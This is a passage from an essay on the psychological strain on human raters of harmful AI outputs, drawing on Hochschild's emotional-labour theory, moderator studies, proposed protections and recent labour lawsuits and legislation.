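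Newer work agrees. *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023) pooled 545 correlations from 175 studies and concluded that emotional labour can help or harm workers, depending on whether they use deep or surface acting. A 2025 meta-analysis by Zhao, Gao and Gao, summarised in *Persona-mediated dissociation* (Sather, 2026), linked surface acting and dissonance to depression, anxiety and insomnia, but found no consistent link between deep acting and poor mental health. Among the 1,552 employees surveyed for *Emotion regulation resource profiles among employees*, surface acting correlated at 0.28 with depression and 0.25 with insomnia, while the correlations for deep acting were close to zero (−0.08 and −0.06).

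Hülsheger and Schewe found that surface acting, or faking the required emotion, explained only part of the link between poor well-being and dissonance, the gap between what people feel and what their job requires. A rater with no audience doesn't have to fake anything but may still have that gap, feeling sick while the guideline calls for a steady 3. If the result carries over to raters, working unseen would remove only some of the strain.

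The kind of rule may matter too. Xu, Cao and Huo, in *Antecedents and Outcomes of Emotional Labour in Hospitality and Tourism*, describe a 2005 study in which Diefendorff and colleagues found that rules about what to express were associated with deep acting, and rules about what not to express with surface acting. Diefendorff and colleagues thought that a positive rule gives people something to aim for. Delta's trainees, for example, could try to see a passenger as a guest in their living room. Raters' rules are nearly all prohibitions, and nobody tells them what they should feel about a threat to a child. Singh, Repchuck and Mohaghan, in *The Complexity of Deep Acting*, surveyed 854 mental health and library workers in Ontario and found more anxiety among those whose jobs required them to hide negative feelings, and surface acting made it worse.

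These correlations can't show that surface acting makes people ill, because exhausted or depressed people may have to fake more when they feel less of what the job requires. emlyon's *How to escape a surface acting spiral* describes research that followed customer service workers over two working weeks and suggests that the effect runs both ways. People with little energy did more surface acting, which exhausted them further. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Emotions at Work*, reviewed 143 studies and concluded that the field needs to move from one-off surveys to studies that question people several times.

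The questionnaires may also fail to distinguish the two kinds of acting. The correlation between the two was only 0.14 in the survey of 1,552 employees, but 0.64 among the psychiatric nurses in *The moderating effect of cognitive re-evaluation*, so nurses who reported a lot of one usually reported a lot of the other. Humphrey also found that the effects differed between individualist and collectivist cultures, so these numbers may not apply directly to raters in Nairobi or Manila.

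On the whole, this research supports Hochschild's view that it is a strain to keep showing something other than what you feel. It gives less support to her worries about deep acting, which seems to do most workers little harm. But she worried that people who reshape their feelings for an employer would stop learning from them, and a questionnaire about exhaustion or insomnia can't detect that, because someone who has lost touch with their anger might report little of either.

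### Is keeping a distance the same as avoiding distress?

Hochschild recommends some distance. She writes that many experienced workers develop a "healthy" estrangement, in which they know when they are acting and when they aren't, and that this protects them from burnout. One flight attendant kept to herself when she woke up depressed and was sociable when she woke up cheerful: "When I'm on, I'm out; when I'm down, I'm in." Yet studies of moderators, including Gauthier and colleagues', link avoidant coping to worse mental health. If keeping a distance is a form of avoidance, these findings conflict with Hochschild's advice.

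In Spence and DeMarco's questionnaire, moderators who scored higher on avoidant coping, such as denial and substance use, had more distress, more secondary trauma and lower well-being. Those who used problem-focused coping, such as planning what to do about a difficulty, did better on all three measures. The paper links emotion-focused coping, such as seeking support, to less distress in one passage and to more in another. These results don't contradict Hochschild, because the questionnaire covered general ways of coping and didn't measure whether moderators kept their work separate from the rest of themselves.

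Paul is practising separation when he gives the letter a 3 without dwelling on the girl, because he is attending closely to the letter as a piece of work. If he drank every night so as not to think about her, he would be trying to get away from his own reaction, which is avoidant coping.

Sather, a counselling scholar, distinguishes protective from harmful distance in sex workers who invent a persona for work. One such worker, in an earlier study by Sanders, said, "You go into a mode… I become her." Sather argues that this distance can protect people when it is voluntary, limited to work and reversible, and when they can still function well. It becomes harmful when it turns rigid or continues after the work ends. The table applies these ideas to raters.

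| | Separating self from job | Avoidant coping | Numbness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rater does | Treats the item as part of the job | Denies the distress, or drinks to forget it | Nothing. The reaction no longer comes |
| Did the rater choose it? | Yes | Partly | No |
| Does it stop after work? | Yes, if it works | Often not. It may begin then | No |
| Can the rater still feel the distress? | Yes | Yes, but tries not to | Barely |

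This distinction is plausible but unproven. Sather presents the persona idea as an untested theory and says no validated questionnaire measures whether such distance is voluntary or reversible.

A rater can also move from one column to another. Sather expects trouble when people use a persona for too long, or can't leave the role and recover afterwards. The American data workers who are on call even when there are no tasks would be at risk, because their shift has no clear end. The same thought can also be sensible or evasive, depending on the facts. "This child doesn't exist" is an accurate reappraisal if the letter is invented but closer to denial if it's real, and the rater usually can't tell which it is.

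The link between avoidant coping and illness is also probably weaker than it looks. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) lists avoiding reminders of the content among the PTSD symptoms that moderators report, so a study that measures both avoidance and PTSD partly measures the same thing twice. Distress may also cause some of the avoidance, because distressed people have more to avoid.

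Hochschild thought separation had drawbacks. On page 184 she writes that people who divide themselves to protect a "real" self give up a healthy sense of wholeness and come to accept the tension between their two selves as normal. Paul's distance may well be better for him than Nadia's devotion, but he may still dislike being someone who can eat a sandwich while rating that item.

### Does a numb rater judge worse?

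If feelings are clues, as Hochschild argues, a rater who no longer feels anything should miss things. No published study seems to have tested this by measuring raters' accuracy as they became desensitised, so the evidence for it is indirect.

Desensitisation seems to be common. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which content moderators develop it naturally as a way of adapting. They also pass on advice to balance it by keeping some emotional distance at work and strengthening protective reactions outside work. However, Spence and DeMarco mention a study in which moderators reported feeling desensitised and detached but also had intrusive thoughts and trouble sleeping. A rater may therefore react less to each new item and still suffer from the old ones.

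Suppression might also make judgement worse by weakening memory. Jane Richards and Gross reported in 2000 that people who hid their emotional reactions later remembered less of what they had seen than people who simply watched. A rater comparing two long replies has to remember details of the first while reading the second, and in the letter the judgement depends on one detail in the last sentence.

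The best evidence that practice improves raters' judgement rather than numbing them comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people who labelled attempts to influence others in text. Their agreement rose over time and models trained on their labels improved, which suggests that the annotators, especially those who were already experts, became more competent. The researchers also thought that the work made people better at recognising subtle manipulation, such as the letter. An experienced rater may be able to recognise a veiled threat without feeling frightened, as a radiologist can with a shadow on an X-ray. But the texts weren't chosen to be disturbing, so the study can't show whether practice outweighs numbness when the texts are disturbing.

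Numbness could help raters judge some outputs. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that harm ratings often follow whatever stands out on the surface. A rater who no longer flinches at swearing may be better at seeing that a foul-mouthed joke is harmless. But numbness would make ratings worse for outputs like the letter, where the threat is only implied.

Ordinary quality checks could easily miss that loss. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), a study that followed its annotators closely, points out that agreement statistics show how well a person aligns with others, not how good the labels are. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs contain a real threat, and two raters have become numb in the same queue. Each flags 19 of the threats and nothing else, and 18 of those are the same. They agree on 98 of the 100 outputs, so their kappa is about 0.94, higher than the score for *Beyond the Explicit*,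 even though each has missed 11 of the 30 threats.

Annotators in the same study said that toxic content distressed them and reduced the time they were willing to work. If sensitive raters work fewer hours or leave, those who react least will remain, and the vendor will check newcomers against their shared standard. A new rater who gives the letter a 3 might then be marked wrong.

A vendor could test for numbness by slipping items that long-serving raters scored in their first weeks back into their queues and giving the same items to newcomers. If the veterans now gave lower scores and the newcomers matched the veterans' original scores, numbness would be one explanation. The veterans might also have learned to judge better, so someone would have to read the items they scored differently.

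## What would protect raters, and what does Hochschild add to the usual remedies?

A vendor that found its long-serving raters missing threats could shorten their shifts, send them to a counsellor or replace them. Hochschild would want to know how much say the raters had over the work. In her view, control makes a job less harmful whatever stance workers take toward it, because workers who get "tips" from above about how to see and feel, and who can't influence when they go on stage or come off it, tend either to overextend themselves and burn out or to withdraw and feel bad about it (p. 189).

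Her example is a dispute over United Airlines' plan to take two flight attendants off each crew on the route from San Francisco to Honolulu. The union fought the cut and won. United's San Francisco base manager called it a multimillion-dollar decision but thought it might have been a good thing, because the attendants had wanted more than money. They had wanted "some say over their work lives" so they could do the job properly. Two extra colleagues in the cabin give an attendant time to treat passengers as guests. For raters, the nearest equivalent is the time allowed per item. A rater with six minutes for the letter about the neighbour's daughter, instead of four, can feel alarmed, check the guideline and calm down before the next item opens.

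Hochschild warns that giving workers control over their work doesn't solve the whole problem. She writes that people who act for a living listen to their own feelings "at low volume" behind the mask, even if they have some control over the stage. This limit matters less for raters, who don't have to perform feelings for an audience, but control wouldn't fully protect them either, because a cooperative of raters who set their own hours and targets would still have to read about torture.

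Her evidence for the benefits of control is a handful of interviews and one manager's remark. Research on stress at work gives the idea some support. Robert Karasek's surveys of American and Swedish workers, published in 1979, linked mental strain to heavy demands combined with little freedom to decide how to meet them. Nobody seems to have tested the idea on raters by giving some of them more control than others.

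### What workers say would help

Zhang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to ask workers what would protect them. They drafted recommendations from a survey of 67 people and interviews with 22, then took the draft to 14 content workers in two one-hour online workshops. The final version, AURA, has eight recommendations. Employers should tell applicants how the material may affect them and keep training people after they start. They should let workers adjust their tools to their own sensitivities and keep improving the tools in response to complaints. They should offer flexible support and help colleagues get to know each other. They should also show workers how their labels help and give them a career path.

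The workshop participants added no recommendations, but they worried about how employers would carry out the existing ones. One said they would be less likely to attend a career event because the time would come out of their production hours. Another feared that "flexible" support would leave workers to make room for it themselves. A third said their team was advertising a job with an "absurdly vague" description.

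Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that no organisation has adopted the eight recommendations and measured the results. The workshops show only that people in fairly good jobs recognise the problems. None of the eight deals with pay, quotas or the right to refuse an item, although interviewees had complained that employers measured their productivity by hours or volume. Some wanted the severity of the material to count too. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, which may have steered the list towards things a company can grant without giving up much authority.

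Showing workers the good they do might not suit everyone. Spence and colleagues' survey of content moderators linked such feedback to lower distress, so a weekly newsletter about children kept safe would probably help most people. But Nadia, the invented rater who feels she is the last person who can help the girl in the letter, may take it as a reason to spend another hour checking the guideline in the evening.

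### Reading less of it

The most direct protection is for raters to read fewer harmful outputs. A vendor can cap the hours a rater spends on them or rotate raters between queues.

It isn't obvious how a cap should work. Suppose a vendor has five raters and 25 hours of severe material a week. It can give each rater one hour a day for five days or five hours on a single day. Spence and DeMarco's results for moderators favour the single day, because people who saw distressing content weekly were much less distressed than those who saw it daily. Zhang and colleagues' survey favours the daily hour, because longer unbroken exposure went with worse sleep. A vendor could compare the two rotas by randomly assigning raters to them and measuring their symptoms after a few months. No one seems to have published such a trial.

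Automated screening can also take the openly vile items out of the queue. A language model could even describe a passage instead of showing it. A rater who learns that a text explains in detail how to torture a prisoner can probably score it without reading it. But a model might summarise the letter to the neighbour as a polite request to drop a complaint, and the rater would miss the threat. Researchers would have to test both what raters miss and how they feel. So far the case for screening rests on the plausible assumption that less exposure means less harm.

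Blurring has a better record, at least for pictures. *But Who Protects the Moderators?* (Dang, Riedl and Lease, 2018) describes an experiment designed for crowdworkers with 785 images, of which 300 showed sex or nudity, 239 showed violence or gore and 246 were harmless. One version would show workers the original images, and two others would blur them lightly or heavily. Three more would keep the heavy blur but let workers lift it by clicking on part of the picture, moving the mouse over it or dragging a slider. Dang and colleagues wanted workers to control how much they saw, when and for how long, which is close to Hochschild's idea of control over the stage.

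The 2018 paper describes the design and a pilot that used only harmless images. In 2020, Das, Dang and Lease reported that interactive blurring reduced moderators' exposure while keeping them fast and accurate. Their experiment supports the tool, but it tested crowdworkers on a short task, so it can't show whether blurring prevents illness over a year.

Blurring is harder to apply to text. Software could hide slurs and gore until the rater clicks on them, but it would leave the sentence about the girl's walk home visible because none of its words is offensive.

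People also differ in what they want hidden. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees needed pictures in black and white, while another looked at them unfiltered to understand the context. In the survey, 24 of the 67 workers could turn off video but never did. A compulsory filter would therefore annoy some people and might make their judgements worse.

Some experimental evidence supports playing the computer game Tetris after seeing distressing images. In a 2009 study by Emily Holmes and colleagues, people who played Tetris half an hour after watching a distressing film had fewer flashbacks over the following week than those who sat quietly. The usual explanation is that the game competes with the memory for visual attention, so it may help raters who mostly read less, unless they picture what they read.

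### Warnings before a task

A warning takes almost no effort to write, but whether workers get one depends heavily on who wrote the task. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design tasks for crowdworkers, 16 in industry and 7 in universities. Most had used Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and their tasks included labelling hate speech and trying to provoke harmful outputs from models.

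Some designers thought an honest description of the task was warning enough. Others mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was, and one relied on keywords such as "toxicity" in the listing. A few named the content and the feelings it might cause, such as fear and depression. Designers mostly judged the risk by intuition. One assumed crowdworkers were used to the internet and would learn nothing new about it, while another calibrated the threshold with a research team. Few faced consequences for getting it wrong. A designer in industry said nothing would happen to someone who failed to warn workers, even though the company had guidelines.

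Designers disagreed about how warnings affect the data. Some believed that prepared workers give better labels, and one had noticed shorter, vaguer answers after failing to warn people properly. Others feared that a warning would prime workers to find whatever it mentioned, or scare off the people whose reactions they wanted. One academic chose not to use Prolific's filter for workers who had opted in to sensitive tasks, because the project needed people who were still sensitive to the material. This is an unusually clear case of a researcher needing workers' distress as a measuring instrument.

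A vendor can warn people about a queue without labelling each item. The notice "About one text in ten in this batch describes or implies violence against children" lets a rater decide whether to start, and they still have to find the threat themselves. The worry about priming is reasonable for labels on single items, since "this item contains a veiled threat to a child" above the letter would give the rater the answer.

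Qian and colleagues didn't test whether warnings protect workers. The closest tests are experiments on trigger warnings, mostly with people who read or watched something briefly. Bridgland and colleagues' 2023 meta-analysis of these experiments found that warnings didn't make the material less upsetting and made people more anxious beforehand. Warnings therefore can't do much for someone who has to keep reading. They are mainly useful for letting people decline, and the tasks in Qian and colleagues' study often fell short on this. One designer assured workers that they could leave at any time with no ill effects, but those who left lost their pay for the task.

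Feedback could at least correct a bad warning, but one platform showed its feedback form only at the end of a task, so people who quit because of the content never saw it. One designer got around this with a pop-up that appeared when someone tried to leave. Another had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their complaints.

### Counselling, colleagues and borrowed rituals

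Trials show that trauma-focused therapy helps many people who already have PTSD. Evidence that employers can prevent the illness is much weaker. A 2002 Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues looked at one popular method, a single debriefing session for people who had just been through an accident or other frightening event. The sessions didn't prevent PTSD, and in one trial the people who received them were worse off a year later. An employer who makes a shaken rater talk through a bad item on the spot may therefore do no good.

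Pendse and colleagues recommend a different sort of debriefing, borrowed from the theatre. Actors meet regularly to discuss how it felt to play their characters, and they "de-role" by doing something to mark the end of the part. Red teamers could use a separate computer profile for attacks, or imagine the malicious user as another person who works beside them. These ideas suit people whose work involves pretending to be, for example, a white supremacist, but raters don't play a character and so have no role to leave.

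Conflict photographers are a closer parallel to raters, because they too have to look at terrible things and record them accurately. Some treat distressing images like radiation, a hazard that builds up with the dose. Each photographer learns their own warning signs in behaviour, emotions, body and beliefs about the work, and cuts back when those signs appear. For a rater, the signs might be drinking more, crying easily, feeling sick and doubting that the scores matter. Photographers also use small rituals, such as imagining bulletproof glass in front of the screen. Pendse and colleagues offer all this as advice, without evidence from trials. The dose idea also depends on being able to cut back, which a freelance photographer may manage more easily than a rater with a daily target.

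The evidence for peer groups is mainly testimony. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees valued group therapy because it showed that coworkers had the same reactions. Another went for regular walks with coworkers to relieve stress. Pendse and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements may not cover feelings, in which case workers from different companies could meet to talk about how the job affects them.

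Employers run most of the formal support, and it helps some people. The 67 workers in Zhang and colleagues' survey rated the usefulness of professional support at 3.9 out of 5, slightly below the 4.1 they gave to disconnecting from work. But one interviewee called the sessions at work a waste because workers weren't allowed to bring up problems from outside the job. A person can be troubled by a divorce and by nightmares about work at the same time, so the rule suggests that the employer was mainly interested in distress that affected production.

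Hochschild had doubts about this kind of therapy. She writes on page 193 that people who set out to get in touch with their feelings make those feelings "more subject to command and manipulation". She was thinking of self-help books and the fashionable therapies of the 1970s, but a resilience course for raters fits her description better, because the employer chooses which feelings to work on. Like Delta's class on anger, such a course can teach people to calm down about a workload that ought to make them angry.

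Her suspicion isn't a reason to refuse help. A rater who learns to slow a racing heart will sleep better, even if the vendor also gains a rested worker. But it matters whether the programme leads to changes in the job or replaces them. If eight of the ten people in a group mention the same batch of child abuse texts, the counsellor could tell management without naming anyone, and management could lower the target for that batch. If nothing the group says can reach the person who sets targets, the programme is mostly management of feeling.

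Zhang and colleagues also suggest software that detects how workers feel and adjusts their breaks. In the afterword to her book, Hochschild describes how managers at the Tokyo Dome Corporation in Japan put video cameras behind the tills of unfriendly sales clerks and shamed them by showing the recordings to their colleagues. Software that detects when a rater is upset could offer a break, but the vendor could also use it to identify and drop the raters who get upset most often.

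### Paying for the risk

Employers don't reliably pay more for emotionally difficult work unless someone makes them. Hochschild cites a pay study for the State of New York in which Ronnie Steinberg and Jerry Jacobs found that "contact with difficult clients" brought workers no extra money. Some Kenyan moderators have gone to court over their pay. According to the South African broadcaster eNCA, 184 dismissed Sama workers, including a man called Brownie who says he watched more than 100 beheadings, argue that their salaries took no account of the risk or the damage to their mental health.

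No trial shows that hazard pay protects anyone's health, and there is little reason to expect it to, except through what people do with the money. Sama's bonus for explicit content gave workers a reason to keep reading. A vendor could use the same money to shorten the week without cutting weekly pay. A rater on $15 an hour earns $600 for 40 hours, and a $5 hourly premium raises that to $800. If the vendor instead pays $600 for 30 hours, it still spends $20 per hour of rating, but the rater reads for ten fewer hours. The vendor would need four raters to do the work of three, and some raters would prefer the extra $200, but only the shorter week reduces their exposure to harmful material.

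Insurance matters because harm may appear after the contract ends. Pendse and colleagues suggest copying SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, whose members qualify for health insurance by earning roughly $27,540 or by working more than 106 days, not necessarily consecutive. The median worker in the Alphabet Workers Union's survey earned $22,620 a year, too little to qualify by earnings, but would qualify by working just over two days a week. Such a scheme would cover raters as they move between vendors, which an employer's own counselling service can't do.

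### Refusing, alone and together

A right to refuse an item does little to protect raters if they lose money, a good rating or access to the next batch by using it. A paid skip would avoid most of this. At $15 an hour, a five-minute item pays $1.25, so three paid skips a day would cost a vendor $3.75 per rater. Some raters would use all three every day for an easier day, and the vendor could accept that expense. More seriously, the raters who skip threats may be the ones best at noticing them.

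Most remedies come in a version that the vendor controls and a version that the rater controls. The table gives invented examples.

| Remedy | The vendor decides | The rater decides |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | A fixed number of severe items per shift | The rater can stop for the day without losing pay |
| Blurring | Software hides whatever it classes as severe | The rater lifts or restores the blur |
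| Warnings | A notice appears before the batch | The notice comes with a harmless batch at the same pay |
| Counselling | A coach whom the vendor chooses | An allowance for a therapist whom the rater chooses |

Hochschild's argument favours the right-hand column, but not in every row. A rater who needs money won't stop for the day, and one like Nadia won't feel entitled to. Countries limit lorry drivers' hours by law because tired drivers are poor judges of when to stop and their competitors may keep going. A compulsory cap protects raters in the same way. Raters who negotiate a cap together have a say in it and still have to obey it, which avoids some of the conflict between control and protection. Hochschild's own example was also collective, since a union won the Honolulu dispute and no attendant could have won it alone.

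Raters and moderators have begun to organise. In May 2023 more than 150 moderators working for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union with the help of Kenya's Communications Workers' Union, according to BHRRC, which tracks companies' human rights records. In the documentary *Data Workers Organizing*, Richard Mathenge describes how the union formed and the conditions at Sama that led to it. Kenya's Data Labelers Association wants better pay, benefits and mental health services. In February 2026 it held an event at the Nairobi Arboretum to sign up members and help them tell their stories, Koebler reports.

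In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union organises people who rate Google's products. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI in 2025, and WIRED reported that two workers had complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency for union rights, that they lost their jobs for speaking up. Independent contractors have no protected right to bargain collectively under American law, so raters whom vendors hire that way can't use the ordinary route to a union contract.

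Raters also have less bargaining power than the United attendants had. United couldn't fly passengers from San Francisco to Honolulu without a crew on the plane, whereas an AI company can move rating work to another country. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried and failed to keep the work when Meta ended its contract in 2026. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan group that campaigns for accountability in technology, said the dismissed workers had six days' notice. A union at one vendor can't do much about a decision like that, but a union or association covering several vendors and countries might, as might a law that makes the client responsible.

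### Lawsuits and legislation in late 2026

Kenyan courts are deciding whether a client is responsible for workers hired through a vendor. The cases concern social media moderators, whom Meta says it never employed. An AI company whose raters work for a vendor could make the same argument. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated content at Sama, alleges human trafficking, inadequate mental health support and union busting, according to Nothias, a scholar at New York University. In a separate case, 187 former moderators seek $1.6 billion over their dismissal. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* reports that Kenya's Court of Appeal upheld their right to sue Meta.

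The cases have moved slowly. In February 2026 a court postponed its ruling in two of them, which delayed the trial, according to Capital News' *Kenya* (2026). In April the Employment and Labour Relations Court ruled in favour of the 187, allAfrica reported. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing in November, so the ruling evidently didn't end the dispute.

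Another 30 former moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings, roughly $930,000 each, over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. *The human cost of keeping social media clean* (Odongo, 2026) draws on the affidavits, internal emails and confidentiality agreements in a claim by 30 former workers in Kiambu, near Nairobi. In September 2026 the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, over working conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary, according to allAfrica. This looks like the first step under a 2017 French law that requires large companies to prevent serious abuses in their subsidiaries and among their suppliers.

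The lawsuit closest to rating work is in California, where a group of contractors sued Scale AI in federal court in January 2025. They alleged that writing and rating prompts about violence and child abuse had injured them psychologically and that the company hadn't protected them. In 2020 Facebook settled a claim by moderators in the same state for $52 million, to be shared among 11,250 people, or about $4,600 each before legal fees. It also agreed to offer regular sessions with counsellors and to show videos in black and white with the sound off by default. The individual payments were small, but few other remedies have changed viewing conditions for so many workers at once.

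Pendse and colleagues point out that safety laws have often followed a public disaster, such as the 1911 fire at New York's Triangle Shirtwaist Factory, which killed well over a hundred garment workers. They doubt that a similar event will prompt laws to protect red teamers, because psychological injury is hidden and carries a stigma. The same is true for raters, so general labour law matters more to them.

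The European Union's Platform Work Directive is the most relevant recent law. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls its workers, the law presumes they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. That could give raters sick pay and ordinary workplace safety protections. Platforms must also assess the psychological risks that their automated management poses to employees and give workers a private way to contact each other, which isolated raters badly need.

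Another clause, which bears directly on Hochschild's concerns, bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This would stop a platform from using automated monitoring of raters' faces to select for composure, and it would probably also rule out sensors intended to help raters by scheduling their breaks. Platforms could still let raters say when they need a break.

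The directive covers work done in the European Union, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A rater in Lisbon who scores threats for an American platform should be able to rely on it, but a rater in Nairobi with the same queue can't.
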